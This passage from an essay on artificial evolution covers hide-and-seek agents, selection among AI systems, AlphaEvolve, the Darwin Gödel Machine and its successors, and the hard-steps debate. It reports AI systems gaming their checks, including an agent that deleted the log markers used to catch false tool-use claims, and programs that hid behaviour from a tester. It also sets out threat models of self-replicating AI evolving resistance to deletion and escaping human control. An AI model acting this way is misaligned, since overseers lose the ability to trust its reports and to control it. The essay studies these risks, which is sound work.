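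The hiders had spent millions of games building shelters, but their skill depended so much on the original game that it gave them no head start on a closely related task. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents carried over general features of what they perceived but couldn't reuse whole skills. Judging by the navigation tasks, the agents' memory did improve during hide-and-seek.

Hide-and-seek is therefore good evidence that competition can produce skills nobody rewarded, but weak evidence that those skills are general. Baker and colleagues expect no further strategies in this world, whose possibilities they call "inherently bounded". They hope richer worlds would lead to more, and two of their findings give this some support. Fewer strategies appeared when they varied the world's layout less, and training never reached the stage where hiders lock away the ramps when each update of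 the network used too little data. A small or uniform experiment would therefore have suggested a much lower limit.

### Training by gradients

Hide-and-seek wasn't artificial evolution in the strict sense, because nothing in it reproduced. All the agents in the main experiments shared one network with 1.6 million adjustable numbers, called weights, and the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, this changes the weights θ after each action by

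Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, b is the reward that was to be expected and α sets the size of the change. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. If a hider happens to lock a ramp and its team then does better than expected, the rule makes locking ramps a little more likely in similar situations. If the team does worse, the rule makes it less likely. Baker and colleagues used a refined version that prevents any single update from changing the network too much.

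In evolution, changes are random, and selection then removes most of the bad ones. Gradient training uses rewards to calculate how to change every weight in a network, which makes it practical to train networks with millions or billions of weights. It requires action probabilities that vary smoothly with the weights, and it normally doesn't change the network's structure. Evolution can alter anything it can copy, including bodies, circuits and the length of a program. It can also keep many different candidates at once, while gradient training usually improves a single network.

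Avida and hide-and-seek training also differ in what could become selfish. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, not whole systems that struggle to survive. An Avida program disappears if it stops replicating, whereas a network that plays hide-and-seek badly has its weights changed.

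The two methods are much alike in the exploits they find, however, because both favour whatever earns reward. An evolutionary algorithm found the bug in Q*bert, while Baker and colleagues' network found several flaws in the simulated physics. Some hiders shielded themselves with boxes and ran out of the play area.

### Language models and their scores

Large language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then often train them further with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Those tests can have the same kind of gap that let an empty list count as sorted.

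When a model trained this way does something nobody asked for, we can't tell from its behaviour alone which part of its training is responsible. Reinforcement may have taught it that exploiting a test leads to reward. It could also be drawing on the many descriptions of cheating in the text it learned to predict.

Boudry raises the same difficulty about deception, arguing that models that seem to deceive people are imitating deceptive humans and have no interest of their own at stake. He may be right about motives, but imitated deception can mislead someone as effectively as real deception. His view also implies that language models are poor evidence that selection can create abilities from nothing. The agents in hide-and-seek are better evidence because they learned to build without seeing anyone do it. Agents that can rewrite their own code may also be able to tamper with the way people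 check them.

### Selection that nobody designed

In all these cases, somebody set up a score or a test. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider what might happen without one in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) of April 2026. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes two kinds of scenario:

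| | Breeder scenario | Ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as success? | people | nobody; whatever spreads persists |
| Who controls reproduction? | people | the systems themselves |
| Example | evolving better prompts for a language model | Tierra |

In the ecosystem scenario, intrinsic selection happens outside the laboratory. Müller and his co-authors worry that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem scenario. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have bred animals for traits that don't help the animals escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help AI escape. The authors add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours the variants that get around it.

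Self-replicating programs could evolve resistance to deletion within a few rounds. Suppose a security tool deletes 99% of the copies of such a program, but one copy in 10,000 has a heritable change that lets it escape. The survivors multiply until they are as numerous as before, and the tool runs again. Each round makes resistant copies a hundred times as common relative to ordinary ones. The ratio of ordinary to resistant copies starts at about 10,000:1 and falls to 100:1, then 1:1, then 1:100 after the third round. This is why the paper calls for complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

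### Would selection favour selfish systems?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection among AI systems doesn't have to wait for them to escape. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin considered sufficient for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. The differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
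3. Offspring inherit these differences.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions for natural selection, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms and allows altruism only in special circumstances, he expects it to favour selfish AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors would be selfish even if it had no desires.

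In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept Lewontin's three conditions but deny that they lead to this conclusion. The conditions also apply to domestication, in which people can select for docility and obedience. They follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and change in small, undirected steps. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once and have some understanding of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more developers plan the process, the less reason there is to expect the results of blind selection. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could become a grave danger.

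Müller and his co-authors reply that the comparison with domestication assumes centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and even if a company selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, or a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by thousands of separate breeders is still domestication, since dogs and crops also came from countless uncoordinated choices. Boudry also argues that varied criteria make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction, and that if criminals bred a system for attack, the harm would come from the criminals' intentions.

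Boudry is right that selection by many people isn't blind, but the exploits show that people who choose the criterion may not get the trait they want. A platform that selects for engagement might end up with a manipulative system even if nobody there wanted manipulation. Ofria controlled which mutants survived and still got programs that hid their speed from him. Boudry says that in a truly Darwinian case of deception, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and the deception would have to be heritable and useful. Ofria's programs fit this description, although their world combined Darwinian selection with breeding, since they replicated by themselves while he tried to control the result.

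Boudry also argues that intelligence doesn't come with a desire for dominance. People have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control than they used to be. However, a chess program can only output moves, so it has no way to resist anyone. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to affect the people who run it. The chess example shows that skill and ambition are separate, but it is weak evidence of what selection would do to agents with that much freedom.

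In July 2026, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. Boudry points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. Müller and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but it could allow evolution to begin.

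An ecosystem scenario requires copies that vary in heritable ways, persist without help and keep reproducing. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that, according to the April paper, people still provide everything that keeps AI systems running. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how close such a scenario is, and they have no agreed way to measure that. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess how evolvable a system is, as well as how capable.

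Even if AI systems started to evolve in the wild, they wouldn't necessarily become more intelligent. Müller and his co-authors stress that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and that evolvable AI could be dangerous long before it matched human abilities. In Tierra, selection for copying produced much shorter programs. An AI agent on the internet would have to deal with people, security software and rival agents, so reasoning might be worth the extra computation there. But much smaller programs that copy themselves faster and don't reason would compete with it for computers.

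## Does evolution driven by language models go further?

Ordinary artificial evolution makes random changes, and most of them are useless or harmful. Suppose a program needs a particular new line of 20 characters, each chosen from 100 possible characters. Random typing has a 1 in 10^40 chance of producing it, about the same as hitting the weasel phrase in a single draw. A language model trained on human code might produce it within ten attempts.

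Some researchers therefore let a language model write the mutations and leave the rest of the process mostly unchanged. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes Evolution through Large Models (Lehman and others, 2023) as an early example.

A model that needs ten attempts to write the missing line supplies about 130 bits of active information by Dembski and Marks's measure. Much of that information comes from the people who wrote the training text. The success of such systems is therefore weak evidence that blind variation can produce intelligence. It bears instead on whether a programmed search that starts from human knowledge can go beyond that knowledge.

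### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve. A person gives it a starting program and an evaluator, which here is another program that scores candidates. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the loop:

1. The system takes earlier programs from its archive and puts them into a prompt.
2. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. One is fast and provides many ideas, while the other is more powerful and provides better ones.
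3. The evaluator checks each new program, runs it and scores it.
4. The program goes into the archive, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs will appear in later prompts.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Since a 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to an optimisation program, which then found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

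Saving one multiplication is useful because the method also works on larger matrices, block by block. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, about 10% fewer.

Google DeepMind described Strassen's method as the best known until then in this setting, although Abraham Waksman had published one in 1970 that takes only 46 multiplications. Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of blocks, so nobody can use it in the same way to save work on larger matrices. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that also takes 48 multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers.

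Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about another 20%. For example, it found a way to arrange 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping. Anyone can check this arrangement by calculating distances.

The language models may have drawn on published work when AlphaEvolve only matched the best known solution. But that can't explain the cases where it found a better one, because nobody had published those solutions. So a programmed search can go beyond what its designers knew and what its training text contained, at least on problems where a computer can check the answer.

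AlphaEvolve has also improved the models that drive it, but only slightly. It sped up one part of Gemini's software by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Even if every new model made another 1% saving possible, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, lists uses in many other fields. The system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a problem in running power grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The mathematician Terence Tao says that such tools let researchers quickly look for counterexamples to a proposed inequality. These examples show that the method works in many fields, provided that someone has a number to improve. However, the company chose them from its successes,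 so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve mostly works on programs that people want for purposes other than improving AlphaEvolve. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests.

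Their system evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which gives the model instructions and tools such as a file editor. The model stays frozen, and only the surrounding code changes. The archive starts with one simple agent, and each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
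2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and then on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Suppose the system picks parents in proportion to their weight, which is an agent's score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three offspring gets a weight of 10. One that solves 30% and has none gets a weight of 30, so the system is three times as likely to pick it.

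The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started to make several attempts at a task, using a model to choose the best one. Human engineers use these methods too. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent designed by people.

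Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% on SWE-bench, 38.0% on a smaller Polyglot test |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% and 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | early gains that soon tapered off |
| No archive, so each agent replaces the last | very little progress on SWE-bench |

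As in novelty search and POET, the archive kept steps that looked like failures. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

The improvements did not carry over equally well to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the original solved 35.6% and the evolved one 36.8%. The Polyglot result is weak evidence of general improvement, though Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence for it.

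SWE-bench Verified is also much less trusted than it used to be. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, mostly ones that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September. The absolute scores are therefore less informative, but comparisons between versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine are still useful because all of them faced the same tasks with the same model.

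In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used a tool. A program checked for false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. Avida's programs had to evolve a way to behave differently during Ofria's test, whereas this agent could edit the code that the test relied on.

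### Freeing the parts that stayed fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine partly answers the critics' objection that people have to remove every limit by hand, since its agents improved their own tools. But people still set the model, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents and the procedure for proposing improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes the rule for choosing parents by counting the successes of an agent's descendants along with its own. If an agent solves 3 of 10 tasks and each of its two offspring solves 6 of 10, the agent's rating is 15 out of 30, or 50%. It ranks above an agent with no offspring that solved 4 of 10.

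Three other systems from 2026 each free a different part:

| System | What can now change | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | the procedure that proposes and makes improvements | the model, the tasks, the scoring and the choice of parents |
| Group-Evolving Agents | what an agent inherits, which now includes the experience of other lineages | the model, the benchmark and the choice of parents |
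| Red Queen Gödel Machine | the evaluator | the model, the scoring software and a set of examples labelled by people or tests |

#### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents practise programming, which helps them rewrite themselves because that is also programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which can edit both.

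Researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The score for paper review rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing system designed by people. The score for robot training rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The gain in paper review looks larger than it is, because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks scored 0.59 on paper review and 0.35 on robot training, and the difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant.

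A second experiment is better evidence that the agents had learned how to improve. The researchers took the part that makes improvements from agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, kept it fixed, and used it to improve agents that grade solutions to mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best grading agent typically scored 0.62. With the original version of that part, the typical score stayed at 0. The evolved version had added records of past performance and a memory of what had worked, which are useful for almost any task.

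When hyperagents could keep changing everything for 200 rounds, however, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, which again was not a significant difference. The experience sped up early progress, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the level the agents could reach.

Yu and colleagues apply a similar method to optimisation algorithms, including evolutionary ones. One agent rewrites the algorithm, and a second rewrites both agents' instructions. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting algorithms outperform human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. The system adapts each algorithm to a known family of problems, so this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

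#### Group-Evolving Agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns only from its own line of descent. If one lineage develops a better editor and another a better way to test code, neither can use the other's improvement. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two parents share their code changes, logs and failures before each produces an offspring.

Parents are chosen by multiplying each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty. Novelty depends on which tasks an agent solves, so an agent that solves the same tasks as its nearest neighbours has a novelty of zero, even if its code is unusual.

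With the same number of agents, the version with sharing scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the version with separate lineages scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Both versions switched to a stronger model partway through, so evolution alone didn't cause the rise from the starting score of 20% on SWE-bench. They switched at the same stage, so it is still fair to compare them with each other. The best human-designed agents scored 71.8% on SWE-bench and 52.0% on Polyglot, but that comparison is less fair because they used a different model.

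#### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

For some tasks no test exists. A program can check whether code works, but there is no simple check for whether a research paper is good. A language model can act as the evaluator, but a fixed one has fixed weaknesses that agents can exploit. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator evolve along with the agents:

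1. One evaluator stays frozen for a certain period and scores all the agents.
2. Other evaluators evolve during this time. The system tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, the best of them replaces the frozen evaluator if it does better on these examples.
4. The system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they are no longer comparable with the new ones.

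In a programming test using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with little time to reason, a simple agent solved 68.8% of the tasks, an agent evolved with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%, and one evolved with a changing evaluator solved 82.1%. The simple agent solved 83.0% when the model had more time to reason, so evolving the code around the model with a changing evaluator helped about as much as giving the model more time.

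The results for writing are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer that had evolved with a fixed evaluator. One reviewer came from the same system, but the other three also accepted more papers from the best evolved writer. However, no human reviewed these papers, and the strictest AI reviewer accepted only 5% of them. In mathematics, the best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed prover. Excluding scores from the system's own grader, the two were practically equal, at 4.03 and 4.08.

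Changing the evaluator did correct one bias. The fixed-evaluator method had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before being replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, though it was less accurate overall than the fixed-evaluator one.

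### Models that judge what is interesting

All these agents work on tasks that people chose. An open-ended system also has to find new tasks, and most possible tasks are pointless. An agent could learn to stop one metre from a wall, then 1.1 metres, then 1.2. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to pick tasks that people would find interesting, on the grounds that the model has learned a lot about human interests from text. Agents trained this way did better than agents given random tasks and agents given whichever tasks they were learning fastest.

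*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has a model write the tasks:

1. A language model receives descriptions of tasks that agents have already learned or failed, and proposes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
2. A model turns the proposal into code for a simulated world, including the reward and a test of success.
3. A model compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.
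4. An agent trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive.

This removes one of POET's limits. POET could generate only terrain, whereas code can also describe moving platforms or objects to carry. The simulator still limits what can happen. The model that judges tasks, a proxy observer of the kind Hughes and colleagues suggested, adds a new limit because it learned its standards from what people had already written.

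Competition can create new challenges without such a judge. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the programming game Core War, in which programs called warriors try to make each other crash. All the warriors' code and data sit in one shared memory, as in Tierra, but in Core War a program can overwrite its opponents. A language model writes the warriors, and each new one trains against all the earlier ones.

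The warriors became better at fighting opponents in general but less varied, as separate runs ended up with similar behaviour. The reverse happened in Hintze's grid world. Core War may simply have a few good strategies that every run finds.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose answer a program can verify. This includes much of mathematics and engineering, but not writing a good novel or choosing a research question. The Red Queen Gödel Machine extends evolution to such tasks by learning an evaluator from human decisions, which ties the evaluator to those decisions.

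Iacob and colleagues' guarantee for replacing evaluators makes the connection explicit. Let Q be an evaluator's accuracy on the labelled examples, and suppose that the system estimates Q with an error of at most η. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

So if the estimates are good, evaluators rarely get worse at agreeing with the labels. But Q can't exceed 100%, and an evaluator with better judgment than the people who made the labels would lose points for disagreeing with them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that labelled data may impose a limit, which they hope to get past with extra goals, like the one that corrected the bias towards AI-written papers. People also chose that goal, after noticing the bias.

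Evolution can produce abilities beyond the evaluator's own, as in the tournament run by a weak chess player. A grader no better than a competent mathematician could select proofs that no mathematician has found, if it can follow each step. The evaluator's limits are a more serious problem for abilities that people can't yet recognise, and when a system can affect its own evaluation, as the agent that deleted the markers did.

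### The frozen model and the loss of variety

In nearly all these systems, the model that proposes changes never learns from the run. Evolution can give it better tools, but Zhang and colleagues accept that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still limited by its model. They suggest that an agent could one day rewrite the program that trains the model, which would take far more computing power. More broadly, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) find in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that self-improving agents rely mostly on fixed learning procedures that people designed, and argue that agents need to evaluate and adapt their own ways of learning.

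Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*. In an earlier system, a model received a text, wrote training material about it and trained on that material. It then had to answer questions without seeing the text. People had written the instructions for making the material, such as an instruction to rewrite the text in several ways. Cheong and colleagues let a model with eight billion weights write its own instructions and choose some of the training settings.

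The model's best instructions led to 45.1% correct answers, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instructions. They beat a weaker set of human instructions. This was one small experiment with a small model, so a stronger model might do better.

In the same experiment, the model quickly began to produce similar instructions whether or not it was given an archive of earlier ones. The archive made the search more robust for a while, but it could speed up the loss of variety. In each round, the model was given only the two best and the two worst instructions so far, and a model that is repeatedly given the same successful examples is likely to write similar ones. Cheong and colleagues conclude that an archive may need an explicit reward for novelty.

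The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this danger by giving every agent a chance to reproduce, but Weng and colleagues found that many of its unusual variants died out without contributing anything. Their remedy, sharing experience between lineages, could make the lineages more alike. Their longest run with sharing had 30 rounds, which is too short to show whether this happens.

### Leaving the region a model finds likely

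A language model can in principle write any text, but it rarely writes text to which it assigns a low probability. So if a hard problem has an unusual solution, sampling more answers may help very little. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that recombining answers can overcome this limitation.

Suppose a model solves problems in ten steps. It starts with algebra or geometry with equal probability, and at each later step it switches to the other approach with probability 1/1,000. A solution that switches after the fifth step appears about once in 1,000 attempts. If a program instead joins the first five steps of one attempt to the last five of another, half of the results switch at that point.

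Xu and colleagues state the general idea in terms of probability. Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, T the number of steps, and H the average of −log P(y) over the model's answers. The typical region consists of all answers for which

|−log P(y) − H| ≤ εT,

where ε is a small constant. Under certain assumptions about how the parts of an answer depend on one another, the chance that an ordinary answer falls outside this region shrinks exponentially as T grows. An answer made by joining parts of separate attempts can fall outside it.

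The formal result shows only that the probability of leaving the region is above zero, not how large it is. Xu and colleagues point out that most answers a model is unlikely to give are also wrong, so their method breaks each problem into smaller goals and gives partial credit for answers that meet some of them, much as the Avida experiment rewarded steps towards EQU. They report that this improved models' performance on hard reasoning tasks where standard training failed. On one such task, a common form of reinforcement learning had lowered a small model's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.1%.

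The probability that a model proposes a given change also depends on its prompt. AlphaEvolve puts its best programs so far into the prompt, so a change that was very unlikely at the start can become likely after several others. The 15 changes that led to the matrix result might have been practically impossible to produce in one step. A frozen model therefore limits each step more strictly than it limits the whole search, but only if the evaluator can detect progress along the way.

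### Does the improvement speed up?

If agents get better at improving themselves, their progress could accelerate. Zhang and colleagues designed hyperagents with this in mind, but they write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". To show self-acceleration, they would need later rounds to bring larger gains than earlier ones for the same amount of computing, on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. Rising scores alone wouldn't show this, and on a test with a maximum of 100% they must eventually level off.

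The critics are also still partly right that a person removes each limit. Zhang and colleagues made the hyperagents' method of improvement editable, and Iacob and colleagues did the same for the evaluator in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Within those limits, though, the agents found improvements that nobody had specified, some of which helped with tasks they had never practised. Zhang and colleagues also report early experiments in which hyperagents changed the rule for choosing parents. No system has yet combined all these freedoms with a model that retrains itself, so nobody knows whether the combination would keep improving or drift away from anything useful.

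## Would open-ended evolution reach intelligence, and at what cost?

Evolution on Earth had no score, no language model and no foresight, and it still produced people. Some philosophers and engineers infer that a large enough artificial evolution could do the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
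2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process to produce.
3. Computers will before long be able to repeat as much searching as natural selection did.
4. So artificial evolution will before long produce human-level intelligence.

Few people in this debate doubt the first step. The second step may rely on a success that was luck, and the third depends on how much searching natural selection did.

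### Would we know if we had been lucky?

Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets that have life. Everyone who wonders about the odds still lives on a planet where it happened. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) sets out this selection effect for the origin of life, following the physicist Brandon Carter, and the same formula works for intelligence. If E stands for the observation that we exist, then

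P(easy | E) = P(E | easy) P(easy) / [P(E | easy) P(easy) + P(E | hard) P(hard)].

Carter sets both P(E | easy) and P(E | hard) to 1, because observers always find that they exist. The right-hand side then reduces to P(easy), the probability we started with, so our existence gives us no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports an objection to those values by Whitmire, who thinks we should use the probabilities as they stood before life began. If life starts on 90% of suitable planets under the easy hypothesis and on 0.1% under the hard one, equal starting odds become 900 to 1 in favour of the easy one.

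Shulman and Bostrom trace a similar disagreement to two rules for reasoning about one's own existence. The rules differ in a case where a coin toss decides whether ten or a thousand people wake up in numbered rooms, and you wake up in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of everyone who woke up. Only 1% of a thousand people would be in the first ten rooms, so you should think it a hundred times likelier that ten people woke up than a thousand. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours the larger group by a factor of a hundred, which cancels this out.

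Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. It also implies that anyone who gives some chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like them should be certain that they live in one. Shulman and Bostrom understand why people find this objectionable, so they also examine what the evidence supports under the self-sampling assumption alone.

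### Crows, octopuses and two kinds of forebrain

A selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, but not that other animals did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines separated from ours long before apes existed. Shulman and Bostrom take such convergent evolution as evidence that evolving a crow's brain from a primitive nervous system isn't extraordinarily hard.

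Work on birds has since strengthened the case. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, match chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor some 324 million years ago. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), studies published in Science that February provide the best evidence so far that the two groups evolved their circuits for intelligence separately. The circuits are still surprisingly similar, which suggests that evolution tends to produce this kind of design.

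The two groups started with some of the same cell types, however. One of the Science studies, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* by Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), found that the two groups share most of the types of inhibitory neuron, cells that damp the activity of others, in this part of the bird forebrain. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* likewise describes forebrain cell populations as deeply conserved across vertebrates whose brains look very different. So similar circuits may have evolved separately in each group from cell types inherited from a common ancestor.

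Shulman and Bostrom had allowed for this. Every clever animal may have inherited something that evolved only by enormous luck, such as a nervous system or some obscure gene in their worm-like ancestor. A crow's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended to human abilities, much as a chess program can't be extended to conversation. No other living species has reached human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many animals extinct and taken over the way of life that a second tool-making species would need.

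### How many lucky steps?

Carter noticed in 1983 that people appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, it would appear late on the few planets where it evolved at all. Carter saw no reason for the typical time to match the lifetime of a star, so he concluded that intelligence is rare and that our ancestors passed one or two very improbable "hard steps".

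Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a revised version of this model. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time t_h, and n hard steps must happen in order. On the rare planets where all of them happen, the last one comes on average at

t_n = n × t_h / (n + 1).

Newer estimates give Earth about 5.7 billion habitable years, and humans appeared about 80% of the way through. The formula then gives n = 4. Watson adds that some steps take a long time to have their full effect. Bacteria that release oxygen, for example, evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. If Δ is the total of such delays, the formula becomes

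t_n = (n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1),

and a Δ of 1.5 billion years lowers n to about 2.7. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, complex cells, animals and people each became possible only after the Earth's environment had changed. We would then have appeared late because geological change is slow. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Watson suggests testing it by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other planets. Finding them would cast serious doubt on the model, if astronomers could exclude sources other than life.

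Most of this dispute matters less to programmers than to astronomers, because computers run on electricity and programmed evolution doesn't have to repeat steps such as photosynthesis. The step that matters is the last one, the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, which appears in all eight lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compare. If that step was hard, artificial evolution might reach the intelligence of a crow but go no further.

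We can't tell how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from when it appeared. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successes, even a lock that would take a million years on average appears to have taken a fraction of an hour. Timing can still limit the number of hard steps, however. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

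### Counting the operations

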